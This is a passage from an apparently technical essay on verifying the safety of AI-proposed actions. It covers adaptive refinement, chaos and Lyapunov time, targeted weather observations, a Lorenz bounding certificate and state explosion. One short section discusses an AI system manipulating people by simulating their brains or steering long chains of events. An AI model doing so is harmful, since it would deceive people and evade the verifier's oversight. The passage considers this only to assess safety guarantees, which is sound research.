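Methods that choose their measurements partly at random can gain from adaption even when the class is convex and symmetric. Whether such gains were possible was a long-standing open problem until Heinrich found the first examples, in which the measurements are function values. For general linear measurements, Krieg and colleagues cite results by Kunsch, Novak and Wnuk. The largest gain, a factor of order $n/\log n$, comes from estimating a very long list of numbers whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The proof with the zero function fails here because nobody can name in advance a function that will be zero wherever a random method looks. For instance, two large numbers of opposite sign may cancel in a sum chosen beforehand, but they are unlikely to keep cancelling if the method gives each number a random sign. The guarantee is on the average error over the method's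 random choices, so a verifier relying on it would have to add the chance of an unlucky draw to its bound.

The theorems also depend on the measurements being linear. Krieg and Ullrich describe an adaptive method that can determine a million numbers, to any desired accuracy, from 21 nonlinear measurements of a certain kind. With linear measurements, it would take a million. But the method requires exact readings, and even slight noise makes its guarantees much weaker. Krieg and Ullrich consider it impractical, and take it as a sign that this class of measurements is probably too powerful to be realistic.

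### Assuming that nothing is hidden

Adaptive methods are popular in practice, even for problems that look linear. Ding, Hickernell and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Adaptive Approximation for Multivariate Linear Problems with Inputs Lying in a Cone* by choosing a different class of functions. They write each function as a sum of standard components and assume, in one version, that the size of the components in a pilot sample limits the size of all the others.

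Such a class is a cone, meaning that it contains every multiple of its members. It is not convex, because averaging two of its functions can cancel their sampled parts and leave a large remainder. Since functions in the cone can be arbitrarily large, no fixed list of measurements can guarantee a given accuracy for all of them. An adaptive method can provide this guarantee by taking more measurements when the values in the pilot sample are large.

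The assumption excludes exactly the functions that the classical proof relies on, which appear to be zero wherever they are measured but are large elsewhere. This is a strong assumption for a safety guarantee, because a rare and severe hazard may have this form. Ding and colleagues point out that no method can succeed for every function, and describe choosing a suitable class of functions as "both an art and a science".

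### How much of the space stays in contention

The theorems on convex, symmetric classes concern the hardest world in the class, and the actual world may be much easier. Researchers who study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes its payoff, have a measure of how much easier it is.

Suppose we want to find the maximum $f^*$ of a function on the unit square. The function changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, where distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical differences. We divide the square into cells that extend $\varepsilon$ from their centres in each direction, and evaluate the function at each centre. We then discard every cell whose value at the centre is more than $\varepsilon$ below the highest value found. At the centres of the remaining cells, the function is within $2\varepsilon$ of $f^*$.

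Let $N(\varepsilon)$ be the number of cells of this size that it takes to cover all points within $2\varepsilon$ of the maximum. The near-optimality dimension is the smallest $d'$ for which some constant $C$ gives

$$N(\varepsilon)\le C\,\varepsilon^{-d'}$$

for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1. The zooming dimension is a closely related measure, which researchers in reinforcement learning apply to pairs of states and actions.

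| Function, at distance $r$ from the centre | Cells for $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Cells for $\varepsilon=0.001$ | Near-optimality dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak, $f=f^*-r$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Rounded peak, $f=f^*-r^2$ | about 200 | about 2,000 | 1 |
| Flat, $f=f^*$ | 2,500 | 250,000 | 2 |

An adaptive method can start with large cells and repeatedly halve $\varepsilon$, dividing only the cells it has not yet ruled out. For the sharp peak, this takes a few readings per halving, however fine the cells become. For the flat function, the method never rules out a cell, so it reads the entire grid. The flat function is the zero function of the classical theorem plus a constant, which is why an adaptive method can do very well on some functions in the class without improving the worst case.

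In verification, the cells that need refining are those where the risk might exceed the threshold. The verifier can rule out cells far below the threshold early, but a probability can't be far below a small threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it can be at most one percentage point below. If the risk can change by 1 per unit of distance, a reading of zero clears only the points within 0.01, so the square needs 2,500 readings even if nothing in it is dangerous. A verifier can sometimes avoid this by working with a physical quantity instead. If a temperature has to stay below 50 and a reading is 20, that reading can clear a wide area.

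### The cluster problem

The quality of the verifier's bounds also matters. Branch and bound is a standard optimisation method that divides a space into boxes, computes a sound bound for each, and discards those that cannot contain the optimum. It often cannot discard many of the tiny boxes around the optimum, which is known as the cluster problem.

Suppose a function falls by $\lambda r^2$ at distance $r$ from its maximum. Suppose also that the computed upper bound for a box of width $w$ exceeds the highest value in the box by $Kw^\beta$. Even if the method already knows the maximum, it cannot discard boxes closer than about $r=\sqrt{Kw^\beta/\lambda}$. In $d$ dimensions, the number of these boxes is roughly

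$$\left(\frac{2r}{w}\right)^d=\left(2\sqrt{K/\lambda}\;w^{\beta/2-1}\right)^d.$$

If $\beta=1$, the number of boxes in the cluster grows without limit as the boxes shrink. If $\beta=2$, the number stays constant but can be very large, for example about a million when $K=4\lambda$ in ten dimensions. If $\beta=3$, the number falls as the boxes shrink. The function is the same in all three cases, so a better way of computing bounds can make local refinement feasible without any new knowledge of the world.

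A verifier that only has to confirm that the maximum is below a threshold can stop sooner, once the error in its bounds is smaller than the gap between the maximum and the threshold. The cluster problem is therefore worst for plans whose true risk is close to the threshold.

### Uncertain Markov decision processes

All of this assumes that the bounds become tight as the cells shrink, but some common models lack this property. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) studies models, such as interval Markov decision processes, that give each state-action pair a set of possible distributions over the next state. The ambiguity of a model is the greatest distance between two distributions in the same set, measured by how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one into the other.

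In April 2026, Gracia and Lahijanian proved that if the ambiguity vanishes as the cells shrink, the upper and lower bounds both converge to the true probability of satisfying the specification under the best controller. This holds for any finite horizon and a broad range of specifications. Repeated refinement reaches any desired gap between the bounds in finite time. They did not show that the ambiguity must vanish for the bounds to converge.

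Interval models can fail it. A common procedure for building them works out where the system can go from each cell under each small range of disturbances. The lower bound on the probability of moving to a given cell counts only the disturbances that are certain to lead there, while the upper bound counts all those that might.

In one example, a system moves from state $x$ to $2x+w$, where the disturbance $w$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the next state must be below 0.5. From a state near 0, the probability of this is about one half. If the states and disturbances are both divided into cells of width 0.01, each disturbance cell leads from the first state cell to an interval of width 0.03, which covers three state cells. The interval never fits inside one cell, so the lower limit on the probability of reaching each state cell is 0. Each disturbance cell has probability 1%,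 and at most three can lead to the same state cell, so the upper limit is at most 3%. In the worst case, 33 cells above 0.5 have probability 3% each and another has the remaining 1%. In the best case, the same is true of cells below 0.5. The bounds on the probability that the next state is below 0.5 are therefore 0 and 1. Cells of width 0.001 reduce the upper limits to 0.3%, but there are ten times as many cells, so the bounds are still 0 and 1.

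A set-valued model avoids this by recording which cells belong together. In the example, 48 of the 100 disturbance cells lead only to states below 0.5, 50 lead only to states above it, and two might lead to either, so the bounds are 0.48 and 0.50. With cells of width 0.001, they are 0.498 and 0.500. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that set-valued models built in this way always meet their condition if the system satisfies some standard smoothness assumptions. In their test on a 20-step temperature-control problem, eight rounds of refinement brought the gap between the bounds below 2% for the set-valued model but did not narrow it for the interval model.

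The problem in the example comes from this way of computing the limits. Intervals with exact limits would solve it, and researchers can compute exact limits for some systems with simple dynamics. For more complicated systems, engineers may refine an interval model for a long time without any improvement and wrongly conclude that the uncertainty is spread throughout the world, when it comes from the model.

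The convergence theorem guarantees that global modeling eventually works for a system whose dynamics are fully known. It allows cells of different sizes but requires even the largest to shrink towards zero, so it does not establish that local refinement is enough.

### Choosing the class

Each of these theorems applies to a class of worlds, so using one requires deciding which class the real world belongs to. Measurements alone cannot settle this. If every reading so far is zero, the world could belong to a symmetric class, where a large peak may lie between the readings, or to a cone in which such peaks are impossible. A child that exceeds its parent would disprove Novak's ordering, but no finite number of readings can prove that it holds everywhere. The justification has to come from other knowledge, such as a conservation law or the design of a machine. It remains an open question which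 class is right for the parts of the world that open-ended AI actions affect.

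## Chaotic dynamics

Weather forecasts fail after a few weeks because small errors in today's measurements grow until they affect the whole forecast. Systems that amplify small differences this way are called chaotic, and local refinement seems likely to fail on them. If a gust in one place can eventually alter a storm anywhere else, the uncertainty about that storm may not come from any one small part of the model. But a safety guarantee need not depend on the storm's exact path, and some properties of a chaotic system are easy to prove.

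### Lyapunov exponents and prediction time

A system depends sensitively on its initial conditions if two almost identical starting states typically evolve into very different ones. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found this behaviour in a model of convection with only three variables. While the distance between two states is small, it grows on average by a constant factor per unit of time. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate of that growth. If the distance is $\delta_0$ at the start and $\delta(t)$ at time $t$,

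$$\lambda=\lim_{t\to\infty}\,\lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\,\frac1t\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0}.$$

A system with many variables has one Lyapunov exponent for each independent direction, and the largest soon determines how fast a small error grows or shrinks. If that exponent is positive and the system stays within bounds, the system is chaotic under the usual definition.

A forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance $\Delta$. Setting $\delta_0e^{\lambda t}=\Delta$ gives the prediction time

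$$t=\frac1\lambda\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day, and each thousandfold improvement in measurement accuracy extends the forecast by about 20 days.

The same formula gives the benefit of local refinement. Suppose 1,000 instruments have independent errors that contribute equally to the eventual error in the forecast, an extreme case of spread uncertainty. Making half of them perfect reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which extends the forecast by one day. Making 999 perfect extends it by only ten days, because the last one still has its original error. But if one instrument accounted for 99% of the variance, making it perfect would cut the error tenfold and extend the forecast by almost seven days. Chaos reduces the benefit of every improvement, but whether the uncertainty is localized depends on how the errors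 are distributed among the instruments.

A sound verifier must cover every starting state that the measurements allow, so the set of states it tracks widens at least as fast as the errors grow. Once that set includes most of the states the system can reach, a worst-case bound on a particular outcome is vacuous.

### Faster growth at small scales

The 20-day figure in the example assumes that errors of every size double at the same rate. In the atmosphere, small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster and then spread to larger scales. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* points out that Lorenz's three equations from 1963 cannot capture this, because they do not describe how different scales interact. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) used a different model and proposed that some flows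 are deterministic in principle but that no observer could tell them from random ones, because reducing the initial errors would not extend the forecast beyond a fixed limit.

A simple sum shows how such a limit can arise. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as large turns over in about 63% of the time. Suppose that measuring eddies down to half the previous size extends the forecast by one day. The next halving then adds 0.63 days and the one after it 0.40 days. With further halvings, the total extension approaches about 2.7 days.

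Researchers still dispute whether the real atmosphere has such a limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection is that Lorenz's equations describe two-dimensional flow, which may not produce the pattern of turbulence he emphasised. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues also question whether a fixed limit follows from the two-dimensional equations. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the largest initial errors in forecasts of two winter storms were at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors may often limit regional weather forecasts. This would help local refinement, because describing the large scales takes far fewer numbers than describing the small ones.

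### Sensitivities that grow without limit

When a model has millions of inputs, changing them one at a time to see which matter takes too much computation. An adjoint model works backwards from the outcome and computes the outcome's sensitivity to every input in a single pass. Programmers use the same technique, called backpropagation, to train neural networks.

Chaos makes these sensitivities very large. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. After 30 steps, the sensitivity of the result to the starting number is $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Multiplying a change in the starting number by this sensitivity gives the correct change in the result when the starting change is far smaller than a billionth. For a starting change of 0.001, the same calculation gives a change of about a million, although the result always stays between 0 and 1.

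In binary notation, each step of the doubling map deletes the first digit after the point. Whether the result after 30 steps is at least one half therefore depends only on the 31st digit of the starting number. If the digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, learning the first 30 doesn't help answer that question. The uncertainty is localized in one digit, but an ordinary instrument can't measure that digit without also measuring the 30 before it.

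Averaging over a long period does not solve the problem. Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, used Lorenz's 1963 equations to study the sensitivities of long-run averages. As the averaging period grew, the adjoint results diverged exponentially from the averages' actual response to a change. *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic ocean circulation model* found that adjoint sensitivities also diverged in a model of ocean currents when the simulated wind was strong enough to make the currents chaotic. They converged when the wind was weaker and the currents were not chaotic. Changing the wind slightly and running the model again gave a stable answer in both cases, but this method needs a separate long run for each input, which is the exhaustive search that the adjoint was supposed to avoid.

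Adjoints still work over short periods. *What Is an Adjoint Model?* says they are useful over longer periods than many people would expect. Forecasters use them to decide which of today's measurements matter for the next few days.

A remedy called shadowing works for long-run averages. If engineers change a parameter and restart a chaotic simulation from the same state, the new run soon diverges from the old one. Usually, however, a slightly different starting state gives a run of the changed system that stays close to the old run throughout, so comparing this "shadow" with the old run shows how the average responds to the change.

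Finding the shadow means solving for the whole run at once, since any small error in its starting state would grow. *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations* (2012) chooses the run with the smallest total squared distance from the original. *A Preconditioned Multiple Shooting Shadowing Algorithm* (2018) notes that the matrix involved is so large that solving the problem directly is practical only for systems with few variables. *Multiple Shooting Shadowing for Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Blonigan and Wang, 2017) also describes the original method as very computationally demanding, and offers a version that can use less time and memory.

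A method that needs less computation works mainly with the unstable directions, those in which errors grow. *Sensitivity analysis on chaotic dynamical system by Non-Intrusive Least Square Shadowing (NILSS)* (2016) tested it on a simulated flow over a backward-facing step. The flow had fewer than 16 positive Lyapunov exponents, and the method took about as much computation as changing one parameter and rerunning the simulation. With many parameters to compare, it would take less computation than rerunning the simulation for each. The number of unstable directions can therefore matter more than the number of variables. But shadowing gives only the sensitivity of long-run averages, so forecasters cannot use it to find which measurements matter for next week's storm.

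### Targeted weather observations

Meteorologists have spent about three decades testing whether a few well-placed measurements can improve forecasts of a chaotic system. According to NOAA's *Targeted Observations Project*, researchers first discussed the idea publicly at a workshop in 1995 and tried it over the Atlantic in 1997. The US weather service adopted it for winter storms in January 2001, after most of the targeted forecasts in early trials improved significantly.

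The forecasters identified a storm that might hit the United States within a week, and chose the place and time of its greatest expected impact. They then took a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states and looked for places where early differences between the forecasts were correlated with later differences in the storm. They used a statistical method, the ensemble transform Kalman filter, to estimate how much the measurements from each possible flight would reduce the forecast error. About two days later, aircraft flew the best route and released dropsondes, small instrument packages that measure the air as they fall.

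*Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data* (Hamill, Yang and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the 776 dropsondes from the programme's 98 flights in the 2011 season improved forecasts. The study ran the forecasting system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with and without the dropsonde data, using about ten million other observations in both versions. The forecasts did not differ significantly, either near the expected storms or across North America. The cases that forecasters had marked as high priority showed no obvious extra benefit. The comparison may even have slightly favoured the dropsondes at short lead times, because the study judged both sets of forecasts against an analysis that included the dropsonde data.

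They suggest that the dropsondes added less because models had improved and the network of other observations had become denser. They also cite evidence that only a small majority of observations improve the next day's forecast, and that much of the improvement comes from large numbers of observations with small individual effects. This resembles the 65 districts of plan B. *Impact of Targeted Dropsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather Forecasts* (Hamill, Cardinali and colleagues, 2012), an earlier presentation of the results, adds that the sensitive areas were much broader than one flight could cover. It concludes that the forecast improvements could not justify the programme in its existing form.

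Other trials were more favourable. *A Review of Targeted Observations* (Majumdar, 2016) found that targeted observations outside the tropics typically reduced forecast error by an average of less than 10%. In the tropics, they usually improved forecasts of a cyclone's track. NOAA puts the improvement from an earlier series of hurricane flights at about 25%. A hurricane is compact and the surrounding winds steer it, so forecasters have a good idea of where to measure.

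Flights over the North Pacific now target atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US West Coast. *Atmospheric River Reconnaissance* (Zheng, Ralph and colleagues, 2025) describes how planners combine computed sensitivities with knowledge of which structures matter, such as the core and edges of the moist band. In tests with and without dropsondes for the 2023 and 2024 seasons, CW3E's *Impacts of atmospheric river reconnaissance dropsondes* (2025) found that the dropsonde data improved rainfall forecasts for California one to one and a half days ahead, and more strongly three to four days ahead.

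These trials show that targeting can help, although the gains outside the tropics have usually been small. They compared extra data with no extra data, so they do not show whether the same number of dropsondes spread evenly would have done worse, and they cannot give a value for the cost ratio $\rho$.

The small gains are compatible with another finding, that errors in weather models are often locally low-dimensional. Within a region, forecasts from slightly different starting states often diverge in only a few independent patterns. *Sparse Sensor Placement for Reducing Forecast Errors in Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) found a related effect in forecast experiments with five extra observations. With a method that looks for the fastest-growing error, the first observation had a large effect, but the benefit of later ones fell rapidly because they tended to measure the same errors again.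 A few numbers may therefore describe most of the relevant uncertainty. But each pattern can cover an area far larger than one aircraft can sample, much as the sensitive combinations in sloppy models involve many parameters.

### Machine-learned weather models

Weather models that learn from past data have reopened the question of how far ahead the weather could be forecast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took 732 starting times in 2020 and used backpropagation through GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, to adjust each starting state until the forecast matched what had happened. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set optimised over 32 days, the forecasts had useful skill for 27.5 days.

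The method requires knowing the future, so it cannot produce a real forecast. Vonich and Hakim present it as evidence that suitable starting states exist. They suggest that errors at small scales may affect the large scales only weakly, in which case meteorologists could forecast well beyond two weeks by measuring the large scales better.

However, part of the improvement was specific to GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model, from the same starting states, the error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The adjustments had corrected faults in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements.

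*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting states. A correction with 90,112 parameters, about 0.25% of GraphCast's total, cut the ten-day error by 86%, and one with only 1,536 parameters cut it by 71%. Adjusting the starting state and the model together did little better than adjusting either alone. Vonich and Hakim say they cannot tell where real correction ends and overfitting begins, and that this casts doubt on their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

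A change can repair a forecast without correcting the part that was wrong, which is a serious problem for local refinement. Vonich and Hakim partly addressed this by accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models' improvements then shrank from 64 percentage points to 10. But errors that both models share can still pass this test.

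More detail, such as a shorter time step, can even make forecasts worse. Learned weather models do not show the very rapid growth of tiny errors that physical models do. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time was skilful for 9.3 days. In the one-hour version, errors grew much faster and skill lasted only 2.0 days.

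The one-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, which compounds its errors. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues had first seen the same pattern in a simple system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on coarse data for the slow variables had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the real system's. The same design trained on complete data reproduced the real error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The coarse network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them individually.

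A coarse model that forecasts well can still be unsuitable for a safety guarantee, because a sound overapproximation must include every outcome that small-scale processes might cause. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned weather models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Over a five-day period in June 2021, the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of uncertainty at small scales. A verifier that treated the range of their forecasts as the range of possible weather could miss dangerous outcomes.

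### A bounding certificate for the Lorenz system

Although nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead in detail, it can be easy to prove that the system never enters a dangerous state. Lorenz's model of 1963 describes a layer of fluid heated from below. In the usual version, $x$ measures how fast the fluid turns over, $y$ and $z$ describe its temperature differences, and

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=28x-y-xz,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac83z.$$

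Its largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.9. To show that the state stays within a bounded region, consider its squared distance from the point $(0,0,38)$,

$$V=x^2+y^2+(z-38)^2.$$

The rate of change of $V$ is $2x\frac{dx}{dt}+2y\frac{dy}{dt}+2(z-38)\frac{dz}{dt}$. When we substitute the three equations, the terms in $xyz$ cancel, and the choice of 38 makes the terms in $xy$ cancel too. This leaves

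$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-20x^2-2y^2-\tfrac{16}{3}z^2+\tfrac{608}{3}z.$$

Separating out $-2V$ and completing the square in $z$ gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-2V-18x^2-\tfrac{10}{3}(z-7.6)^2+3080.5\ldots\;\le\;3080.6-2V.$$

So $V$ falls whenever it is above 1,540.3, that is, when the state is more than about 39.25 from the centre. A state that starts inside the ball of radius 39.3 around the centre can therefore never leave it, so $x$ always stays below 40.

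The function $V$ is a certificate that anyone can check with a page of algebra. The proof needs no simulation, precise starting state or refinement, and it also tolerates errors in the model. Suppose an unknown disturbance, however complicated, continually pushes the state in any direction at a speed of up to 1. This adds at most $2\sqrt V$ to $dV/dt$, and the same argument then works for a ball of radius 39.8.

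| Question about the Lorenz system | What is needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| Will $x$ ever exceed 40? | The certificate above |
| What share of the time is $x$ positive in the long run? | Symmetry between $x$ and $-x$, which gives one half |
| Will $x$ be positive at time 30? | The starting state to about 12 decimal places |
| Will $x$ be positive at time 100? | The starting state to about 40 decimal places |

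The certificate is loose. In simulations, $x$ stays within about 20 of zero, so a specification that required $x$ to stay below 25 would be true, but proving it would require a better certificate than this $V$, and finding one may be hard. The proof also depends on the structure of the equations: the chaotic terms only exchange energy between the variables, while friction removes it. Many physical systems have a similar structure, but nobody has shown that economies or societies do.

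### Noise and long-run statistics

Many safety specifications limit how often something may happen. For these, the relevant object is often an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that stays the same as the system evolves. It can be used to calculate the fraction of time the system spends in a dangerous region.

*How to lose at Monte Carlo* (2019) presents a simple system without noise whose typical long-run statistics no algorithm can compute. However, real systems are noisy, and noise can remove this difficulty. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) proved that invariant measures become computable under almost all natural kinds of noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the system has only one invariant measure. For systems whose equations are easy to integrate, the time needed to compute it grows only as a power of the number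 of digits required.

Noise helps because it makes the system's later behavior depend less on its past. Suppose that at every step, whatever the current state, there is a 10% chance that noise moves the system to a state drawn from one fixed distribution. If two copies start in different states but receive the same noise, they reach the same state at the first such draw and stay together afterward. After 100 steps, the chance that they are still apart is at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. The system's statistics after 100 steps therefore hardly depend on the starting state, so measuring it more accurately would barely improve predictions of them.

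Forgetting takes longer when the noise is weaker. If the chance per step is 0.1% instead of 10%, the same result takes about 10,500 steps. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) examines how much memory the computation needs. The original algorithm uses memory that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise level. For a suitable class of systems, a better algorithm uses only a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ plus a very small term for the required precision, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

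These results assume that the verifier knows the equations and the noise. They also concern the long run, so they do not bound the risk during the first few days after an action. Computing a distribution over many variables can be impractical even when possible in principle.

### Chaos in brains

The outcomes of many AI actions depend on how people respond. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that human brains may be chaotic in ways that matter. Individual neurons and small networks behave chaotically under some conditions. The Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7, is typically less than a second for this kind of chaos. If it were half a second, a brain scan a million times more accurate would extend a prediction by about seven seconds. Even a near-perfect copy of a brain would then soon stop matching the original.

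AI Impacts takes this to mean that an AI system could not learn how to manipulate someone by simulating that person's brain. The same limit would apply to a verifier checking a message by simulating its readers. It would also limit some elaborate plans, which AI Impacts compares to pinball. No player, however intelligent, can predict the ball after more than a few bounces. An AI system can't plan around details it can't predict, so a verifier has less reason to fear harm that depends on steering a long chain of unpredictable events, though unplanned harm remains possible.

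The evidence for chaos is much weaker for whole brains than for neurons. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of whole-brain activity, except in unusual cases such as epileptic seizures. It also accepts that much behaviour is predictable, because the relevant parts of the brain may not be chaotic or may have stable statistics. For example, almost all drivers stop at red lights, even if the activity of their individual neurons is chaotic.

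A verifier needs a bound on the probability of a harmful response, and rarely needs to know a person's exact thoughts. Data from many similar people who received similar messages may provide that bound. AI Impacts raises the possibility that these probabilities might also change chaotically, but makes no strong claim that they do. So although chaos in neurons is a good reason to doubt brain simulation, it is a weak reason to think that human behaviour has no useful bounds. Whether past data cover a new kind of message is a separate and probably harder problem.

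### Safety questions and amplified details

The small details that chaos amplifies matter to a safety question only if some of the chaotic system's possible trajectories are harmful and others are not. For example, a dam that can hold the largest flood physically possible in its valley is safe in any weather. The distinction between details that affect safety and those that don't also matters for measures of an AI system's overall impact, because almost any action eventually changes the weather somewhere.

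Suppose instead that an AI system proposes to lift a heavy load by crane three weeks from now. Strong gusts, which occur on 5% of days at that time of year, would make the lift dangerous. At three weeks' notice, a better weather model is unlikely to bring the risk below a 1% threshold. Even modeling the whole atmosphere might not help, so $\rho$ has little meaning here. Chaos can make local refinement take as much work as global modeling while a forecast is still possible, but neither works past the prediction time.

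The plan may still be easy to fix. The AI system could propose lifting the load only if that morning's forecast is calm. If dangerous gusts follow a calm forecast one time in 500, the risk is 0.2%, and the verifier can approve the plan three weeks ahead without knowing the weather. Repeated measurement helps in the same way with actions that take longer. If errors double every two days, measuring and correcting daily limits their growth to about 40% between corrections.

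This remedy requires an opportunity to wait, stop or correct. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI concede that the approach suits domains not dominated by chaos, but a chaotic domain can still be manageable if actions in it are reversible. A new organism, however, may be impossible to recall once released, and if the harm depends on where the wind carries it over the following months, nobody can forecast its path. A verifier would then have to bound the probability of harm across all the paths the organism might take. If that probability is above the threshold, the plan is too risky, and a more detailed model of today's wind would not change that.

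## High dimension and state explosion

The Lorenz system is hard to predict even though it has only three variables. Adding variables causes a different problem, because each one multiplies the number of states to check. One variable divided into 100 levels has 100 cells, but ten such variables have $100^{10}=10^{20}$. A computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about 3,000 years. A system of $n$ components with $k$ states each likewise has $k^n$ joint states. McMillan calls this growth the state explosion problem in *Symbolic Model Checking*. If each of the 65 districts in plan B can be normal, strained or failed, together they have $3^{65}$ joint states, or about $10^{31}$.

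The verifier for plan B did not have to check those joint states, because it could add up 65 separate bounds. The explosion matters only when the answer depends on how the parts combine, and even then it doesn't always matter. Since the early 1990s, engineers have used binary decision diagrams to check some circuit designs with more than $10^{20}$ states. These diagrams store a set of states as a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. For example, 100 switches have about $6\times10^{29}$ settings in which an even number of switches are up. A diagram of that set has only 199 questions, because at each switch it has to track just whether the count so far is odd or even.

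Chan, Anderson and colleagues conclude in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements* that the limit is now the size of the binary decision diagrams rather than the number of states. That size depends on the structure of the system. For some communication protocols, engineers have done much better with a plain list of states.

### The lower bound of Chow and Tsitsiklis

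Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved how fast the work must grow for continuous states when no such structure is available. In their setting, the state is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube and the action a point in an $m$-dimensional one. Every step has a cost, and a cost $t$ steps ahead counts only $\alpha^t$ as much, where the discount factor $\alpha$ is below 1. An algorithm can query the cost of any action in any state, and the probability density of moving from any state to any other under that action. To compute the lowest achievable expected cost from every state to within $\varepsilon$, it needs in the worst case at least a constant times

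$$\left(\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\varepsilon}\right)^{2n+m}$$

queries. The exponent is the number of coordinates in a query: $n$ for the current state, $n$ for the next state and $m$ for the action. The quantity $1/(1-\alpha)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. With three state variables and one action variable, the exponent is 7, so halving the error multiplies the queries by 128. With ten state variables and two action variables, it is 22, and halving the error multiplies them by about four million.

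If the effect of the starting state fades quickly, $(1-\alpha)$ replaces $(1-\alpha)^2$. A verifier that checks one fixed policy has no actions to compare, so $m$ drops out of the exponent but $2n$ remains.

The proof resembles the one with the zero function. If an algorithm makes too few queries, it leaves many small cells of the query space unqueried. An adversary can then change the probabilities in those cells so that the system moves to lower-cost states slightly more often. Every answer the algorithm received stays the same, but the true cost changes by more than $2\varepsilon$, so its estimate must be off by more than $\varepsilon$ in at least one of the two cases.

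The bound also holds for algorithms that use earlier answers to choose each query, and a uniform grid needs at most a constant multiple of that many queries. So in the worst case, the ratio $\rho$, measured in queries, cannot fall towards zero as the required accuracy increases.

The result assumes only that costs and probability densities change at a limited rate. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a smaller exponent for smoother functions. The result applies to computing the lowest cost, not to finding the policy that achieves it. Chow and Tsitsiklis withdrew a short argument that the same bound applies to finding a near-optimal policy in a 2007 erratum to *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, although they still consider the claim most likely true. Rust's *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality* proved that randomized algorithms avoid the exponential growth for one subclass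 of these problems, those with finitely many actions.

### How the refinement loop degenerates

Counterexample-guided refinement avoids most of this work when only a few distinctions between states matter, but it can keep adding distinctions that don't help. Suppose two meters count the litres entering and leaving a pipe. Both start at zero, and at every step one litre enters and one leaves. The specification is that the readings never differ, and the program can split blocks only by the reading of a single meter.

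The first abstraction merges all positive readings, so after one step the system is in a block that includes "3 in, 2 out", which produces a counterexample. A replay shows that the counterexample is false, and the program gives the reading 1 its own block. The next false counterexample takes two steps and the one after it three. The loop never ends if the meters are unlimited, and if they stop at a million, it ends after about a million rounds, when every reachable state has its own block. This is the finest partition, and building it one counterexample at a time takes more work than starting with it.

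A program that could split blocks by whether the two readings are equal would finish almost immediately, because adding one litre to both keeps them equal. The system is simple, but the loop degenerates because of the splits available to it.

Engineers could instead compute a perfect abstraction before they start. Bisimulation minimization merges two states only if each can match every move of the other, now and at all later steps. It yields the smallest model that preserves every property expressible in a standard logic, so it never produces a false counterexample. But in experiments on proving that a system never enters a bad state, three minimization algorithms each took at least as much computation as checking the original model by working backwards from the bad states. In tests on probabilistic models, minimization often shrank the model greatly but usually did not reduce the total running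 time. The perfect abstraction preserves far more than is needed to answer one safety question, and finding it can raise $\rho$ above 1.

Abstraction takes less work when it doesn't require building the detailed model first. Clarke, Grumberg and Long constructed abstract models directly from a program, without examining the full model, and used them to verify a pipelined circuit with an enormous number of states.

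### Neural networks that steer aircraft and cars

Closed control loops show how the computation needed for verification grows in practice. An open-loop check covers a single decision, such as whether a neural network outputs a turn command when another aircraft approaches from straight ahead. Proving that the vehicle never collides with anything requires a closed-loop check, which follows the network and the vehicle together over many decisions.

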